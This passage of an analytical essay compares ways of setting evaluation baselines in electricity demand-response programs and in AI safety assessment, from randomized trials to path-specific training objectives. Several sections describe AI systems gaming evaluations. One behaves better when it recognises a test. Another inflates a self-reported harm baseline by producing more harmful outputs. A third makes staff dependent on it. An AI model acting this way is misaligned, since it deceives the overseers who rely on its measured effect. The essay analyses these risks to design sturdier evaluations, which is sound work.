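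Random control groups also have to be large, especially when few people accept an invitation. In the example with 15 percent participation, dividing by 0.15 multiplies the margin of error by almost 7, so the trial needs about 44 times as many homes as one in which everyone takes part. Control homes also lose the chance to earn payments.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In medicine, evaluators use the same method to compare doctors with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, radiologists used AI. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms.

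Finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent more harm, because some tumors would never have caused illness. The trial therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, either because screening had missed them or because they had grown quickly. These were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two results imply that AI increased the number of cancers found at screening by much more than it reduced the number diagnosed between screenings. Suppose the groups are the same size and 100 women in the group without AI are diagnosed between screenings. If screening found 73.8 percent of all cancers in that group, it found about 282. The AI group would have 88 diagnoses between screenings and, at 80.5 percent, about 363 cancers found at screening. That is about 80 more cancers found at screening, but only 12 fewer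 diagnosed between screenings. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.

The AI system has little influence over the number of diagnoses between screenings, because most of them begin when a woman notices a symptom and sees a doctor. That makes this number a better safety measure than one that depends on the system's own readings. But these diagnoses are much rarer than those made at screening, so even 106,000 women were not enough to settle whether AI reduced them.

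### Effects that reach both groups

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment, under the conditions of the trial. It captures changes that occur only in the treated group, such as the thermostat habits in Sacramento. But if the AI adds s to the harm in both groups and prevents an amount t in the treated group, the measured effect is

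(y + s) − (y + s − t) = t

where y is the harm there would have been without the AI. The added harm s cancels out, however large it is.

In Sweden, this could happen if the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups and lost skill through using the AI. Hospitals might also employ fewer radiologists, as interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in their reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. With fewer radiologists, hospitals may no longer be able to have two people read every mammogram. A future trial would then have to compare AI with a weaker alternative, and the AI could look better without having improved.

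Suppose hospitals in cities without an AI system make 10 serious errors per 100,000 cases. In other cities, the system handles half of all cases, chosen at random. The error rate there is 9 in the cases it handles and 13 in the rest, where staff make more errors because they are out of practice. A trial within those cities shows that the system prevents 4 errors per 100,000 cases. But the overall error rate in those cities is 11, so they are worse off than the cities that never adopted the system.

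An evaluator can detect this by randomly assigning whole cities to use the system or go without it. The sample is then much smaller, since 20 cities count as 20 units however many patients they treat. The design also misses effects that cross city borders, for instance when doctors move or when every medical school starts teaching students to work with AI.

Companies often release products in stages, and one practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed sees this as an easy source of evidence. The company cannot supply everyone at once anyway, so the places still waiting can serve as a comparison. The order has to be unrelated to how well the system is likely to do in each place. If the company starts with hospitals that were already improving, the system will appear to have caused the improvement. The comparison is also possible only until the last hospital gets the system.

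### Control groups that can get AI elsewhere

Evaluators can sometimes correct for control participants who secretly use a similar AI system. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 10 to 30 percent. If a quarter of the control group uses an equally good model, the group's success rate rises to 15 percent, and the study reports an increase of 15 points instead of 20.

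If the evaluator knows how many people broke the rules, they can correct the result with the formula from the British trial. The share using AI differs by 75 percentage points between the groups, so dividing the measured effect of 15 by 0.75 gives a corrected effect of 20. This works only if the rule-breakers gained about as much from AI as other participants did.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who suggested several ways to prevent or detect rule-breaking. Evaluators can give participants restricted laptops, block websites, keep the groups apart and monitor AI use. They can also offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Some practitioners suggested removing the data of people who broke the rules, but if the most determined participants are the most likely to cheat, this leaves a weaker control group and makes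 the AI's effect look larger.

The developer may also change the model. One practitioner noticed while planning an experiment that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If the model changes during the study, the results combine data from two different systems. The developer could cause this accidentally with a routine update, or deliberately to make the model look safer. According to Paskov and colleagues, studies could be more rigorous if developers guaranteed access to a fixed version until the study ends.

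Participants also know whether they have AI, so evaluators cannot separate the model's help from the confidence or effort that comes with having it. Drug trials solve this problem with a placebo. The measured effect also depends on participants' skill. One practitioner expected a novice to gain little from AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A study can therefore measure a model's current effect correctly and still underestimate the danger of releasing it, because people will have years to learn to use it.

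These studies are also small. The median study that the practitioners discussed had 110 participants. With participants split equally between two groups and success rates of 10 and 30 percent, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 15 points either way. Larger studies cost more, and METR found that some people refuse to work without AI.

### Making a false forecast expensive

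A program can also ask customers what they expect to use and penalize exaggeration. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) proposes that every customer report its own baseline before an event. The aggregator then asks only some customers, chosen at random, to cut their use, and pays them for each kWh they use below their reported baselines. The other customers pay a penalty for each kWh by which their use falls short of what they reported.

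Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per kWh, the reward is 60 cents, the penalty is 20 cents, and the aggregator calls on 20 percent of customers. A customer that would use 10 kWh but could do without all of it considers reporting 12 kWh.

| | Chance | Gain from reporting 12 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator calls on the customer | 20% | $1.20 |
| The aggregator does not call on it | 80% | −$0.40 |
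| Average | | −$0.08 |

If the aggregator calls, the customer cuts its use to zero and collects 60 cents for each of the 2 imaginary kWh. If the aggregator doesn't call, the customer can use 10 kWh and pay a 40-cent penalty, or waste 2 more, which also costs 40 cents. Exaggerating therefore loses the customer 8 cents on average. Reporting 8 kWh also loses money on average, because the customer would lose $1.20 of its reward if called and gain nothing if not.

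In general, let r be the reward, e the retail price of electricity, and α the chance that the aggregator calls. Exaggerating by one kWh gains r with probability α and costs e otherwise, so it does not pay if α × r is at most (1 − α) × e. This gives

α ≤ e ÷ (r + e)

In the example, the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25 percent. The penalty does not appear in the formula, because a customer facing a very high penalty can avoid it by wasting electricity. Raising the penalty above the retail price therefore doesn't reduce the incentive to exaggerate.

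Muthirayan and colleagues prove that customers will report their true baselines if α is within this limit, the penalty is at least the retail price, and the reward is at least the highest value any customer places on a kWh, minus the retail price. Customers the aggregator calls will then cut all the use they can do without, and the others will use exactly what they forecast, so nobody pays a penalty.

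The proof assumes that each customer knows in advance exactly how much electricity it would use, and that it values every kWh equally up to that amount and not at all beyond it. In a fuller version of the scheme, customers also report how much they value electricity. Muthirayan and colleagues show that each customer still does best by reporting honestly in this version, whatever the others report.

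The main drawback is that the aggregator must recruit many more customers than it calls. At Consolidated Edison's reward of $3 and a retail price of 20 cents, the limit on α is 0.20 ÷ 3.20, or one in 16. This matches the break-even point in Ellman and Xiao's model, where running appliances for no purpose pays only if more than one day in 16 is an event day, because in both cases the customer wastes 20 cents for a chance to earn $3. To get 1,000 homes to cut their electricity use, the program would have to enroll 16,000.

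Real customers can't predict their use exactly. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) allows for this and charges customers whom the operator does not call for using more or less than they forecast. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, while the possible reward rises by the full price of each exaggerated unit. Customers therefore still exaggerate a little, and the paper claims only that the mechanism keeps inflation under control. It also considers leaving small errors unpenalized, because otherwise some customers would lose money by joining.

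Customers might tire of making forecasts, or not know how much they normally use. The 2019 paper predicts that software will eventually make the forecasts for them. That may work, but the software would also be good at predicting when the operator will call. A customer that is sure of being called has no reason to report honestly, so the operator has to keep its selection unpredictable until customers have submitted their reports.

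A customer who reports honestly can still change the true counterfactual. For example, a factory can keep an inefficient motor, truthfully report the extra energy it uses, and collect a reward when the operator calls for a reduction.

An evaluator could use a similar scheme to set the baseline, instead of relying on an AI system's past record. Suppose a developer wants credit for a safety filter that several hundred companies will use. The developer first forecasts how many harmful outputs the system would produce at each company without the filter. The evaluator then turns the filter on at a few companies chosen at random, and penalizes the developer if the system produces fewer harmful outputs at the others than forecast. The other companies already serve as a control group, but the forecasts give a baseline for each company, which is useful if the companies are very different.

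The weakness is that the system could make an exaggerated forecast come true by producing more harmful outputs. In the electricity case, e is the retail price the customer pays for wasted power. In the AI case, e is what each extra harmful output costs the developer. If that cost is $100 and the developer earns $900 for each harmful output the filter prevents, the evaluator can turn the filter on at no more than 10 percent of companies without making exaggeration profitable. If harmful outputs cost the developer nothing, exaggeration is always profitable. Leaving nine in ten companies without a filter is acceptable only if the harm is minor or the whole test is simulated.

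A system's forecast also can't replace a comparison with people. The system might predict how many errors doctors would make without it, but an evaluator could check that prediction only by observing doctors working without the system, which requires a control group.

### Promised levels and physical tests

Customers who promise to drop to a fixed level have no baseline to inflate, but the promise achieves little if they were already below that level. MISO, the Midwest grid operator, has tried to address this with stricter tests. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes the rules, which FERC accepted in November 2025. A customer with a promised level must start the test at either 80 percent or more of its highest hourly use, or at least the most it uses in the hours MISO plans around, and must finish at or below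 the promised level. Other customers must show the full cut they registered.

Suppose a factory's highest hourly use is 100 megawatts and it promises to drop to 30. Under the 80 percent rule, it has to be using at least 80 when the test starts, so it can no longer pass by sitting idle. Passing the test shows that it can cut at least 50 megawatts.

MISO also made it harder to skip the test. Customers could previously skip it by accepting a higher penalty for failing to deliver. Now they need a specific reason, such as having successfully answered a real call in the last three years and not having changed how they operate since. MISO argued that the new rules would help prevent fraudulent registrations.

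The test shows what a customer can do, but not what it will contribute in an emergency. If the factory usually runs at 50 megawatts on the days when MISO needs help, dropping to 30 saves only 20 megawatts. The factory can start more machines just before the test, as the Baltimore stadium could turn on its lights before an event, but that is legitimate here because the test is meant to show that the machines can stop.

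Strict rules can also drive away honest customers. In October 2026, FERC approved tougher penalties for customers in the Midwest that fail to deliver. Two commissioners urged the parties to watch whether the penalties would drive good performers out of the market (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*).

Commissioner Judy Chang had made a detailed version of this complaint in June, in her dissent from a FERC order on how much capacity MISO lets each customer sell. Under the new rules, a customer that is unavailable for one hour of an emergency counts as unavailable for all of it. Suppose a customer offering 10 megawatts misses one hour across five four-hour emergencies. It was available 95 percent of the time, but MISO would credit it with only four of the five emergencies, which limits it to 8 megawatts. Chang also objected that MISO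 would judge most of these customers on one year of performance instead of three, and that it would require customers that promise to respond quickly to have meters that record every five minutes, whereas many homes have meters that record every 15 minutes.

A commissioner who voted for the order conceded, in a concurrence published by FERC, that parts of it might leave significant demand response "effectively benched". These were predictions, and the auctions under the new rules should show how many customers leave. MISO's 2026/27 auction bought more than 13 gigawatts from customers and their generators. But the remaining customers' performance will be a poor guide to whether the rules worked, because the average rises if the weakest performers leave, even if nobody has improved.

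An AI evaluator can run a similar test by sending a system staged attacks and counting how many succeed. Following MISO's rule about the starting level, the evaluator should first check that the attacks succeed without the safeguard, because blocking attacks that any system would have stopped shows little. The evaluator should also repeat the test after every change to the model, because MISO's exemption for customers that have not changed how they operate would seldom apply to a system that its developer updates every few weeks. Unlike a factory's machines, an AI system that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test.

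### Old records and absolute standards

A system cannot change a record that someone else made and stored before the system arrived. A hospital, for example, could record its error rate for the two years before it adopts AI and keep the case files, so that later evaluators can count errors before and after adoption by the same rules. The hospital has to collect these data before anyone knows how useful they will be, and a hospital that already uses AI can no longer collect them.

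A record from before the AI system was adopted becomes less useful as other things change. Suppose a hospital made 10 serious errors per 100,000 cases before adopting the system, and better drugs and equipment alone would have lowered this to 7 within five years. If the hospital makes 8 after five years, an evaluator using the old record would credit the system with preventing 2 errors, although there is 1 more than there would have been without it. The evaluator could adjust the record using the trend at hospitals without AI, as long as some remain and the system has not influenced them.

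An absolute standard, such as no more than 5 serious errors per 100,000 cases, needs no record or control group. It does not measure what the system has changed, but a regulator may care more about whether the system is safe enough. The standard can become outdated. If technology improves until a competent system makes only 1 error per 100,000 cases, a limit of 5 lets poor systems stay in use, and if patients become sicker, even a good system may exceed it. The operator can also meet the limit by turning away difficult cases, so the standard has to specify which cases count.

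Unlike electricity programs, AI evaluators can store an old version of a system and run it on today's cases. If the old version makes 9 errors and the new one makes 7 on the same cases, the difference does not depend on whether cases have become harder over time. However, attackers may have spent years learning to defeat the old version, which would make the new one look better by comparison.

### Training that ignores the baseline

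The designs so far protect the baseline from a system that may have a reason to move it. A developer can also try to remove the reason. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system only on the effects that reach its reward by acceptable routes. They start from a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. For a system that earns credit for reducing harm below a baseline, the main routes are:

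actions → harm Y → credit (B − Y)

actions → record in the reference period → baseline B → credit (B − Y)

actions → people's skill → true counterfactual Y0 → baseline B → credit (B − Y)

The developer wants the system to earn credit only by the first route. The developer therefore marks the reference-period record and people's skill as "delicate", parts that the system should not use as a means to an end. During training, the developer calculates the reward as if the delicate parts had developed as they would under some default behavior. If a is what the system does and d is the default, the reward changes from B(a) − Y(a) to B(d) − Y(a).

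Suppose the baseline would be 10 under the default, and training can produce one of three systems:

| System | Harm Y | Baseline B | Ordinary credit | Credit with B held at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the baseline alone | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Inflates the baseline and works less well | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Works best but raises the baseline as a side effect | 8 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

With the baseline held at 10, the second system no longer beats the first. But the third still wins, because the new objective neither rewards nor penalizes raising the baseline. Removing the incentive to change the baseline does not prevent accidental changes to it. If the evaluator then measured the third system against the actual baseline of 14, the result would still overstate the system's effect.

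In this simple case, B(d) is the same whatever the system does, so the new objective amounts to minimizing harm. The developer could get the same result by leaving the baseline out of the reward and using it only to evaluate the finished system. If the reward also counted harm during the reference period, the system would have a reason not to perform badly then.

Path-specific objectives are more useful when a delicate part of the world also affects the harm directly. Pharmacists' skill, for example, affects how many errors get through even with the AI running. If the developer holds skill at its default level when calculating both B and Y, the system gains nothing by making pharmacists dependent on it. It also gains nothing by teaching them, which the developer might have wanted it to do.

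The developer also needs a model of how the pharmacists' skill would have developed under the default, and errors in that model will affect the training. The method covers only the routes in the diagram, so a system could still learn to use one that nobody thought of. If the developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the highest measured credit, this selection brings back the incentive, as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

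### Matching the design to the influence

| Design | Inflating the estimate | Changing the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Random control group of individuals | Prevents it if the measured party can't influence the control group | Misses changes that reach both groups |
| Random assignment of whole cities or hospitals | Prevents it on the same condition | Detects changes within each city or hospital, but not those that spread further |
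| Self-reported baseline with random calls | Discourages it if calls are rare and exaggeration is costly | Does not prevent it |
| Promised level with a physical test | Leaves no estimate to inflate, but does not measure the true effect | Guarantees a ceiling whatever the counterfactual |
| Record from before deployment | Prevents it if someone else made and holds the record | Is immune at first, but becomes outdated |
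| Absolute standard | Leaves no estimate to inflate, but does not measure the true effect | Is unaffected, but may become too lax or too strict |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the incentive in training, but allows accidental inflation | Removes the incentive if the diagram includes the route, but allows accidental changes |
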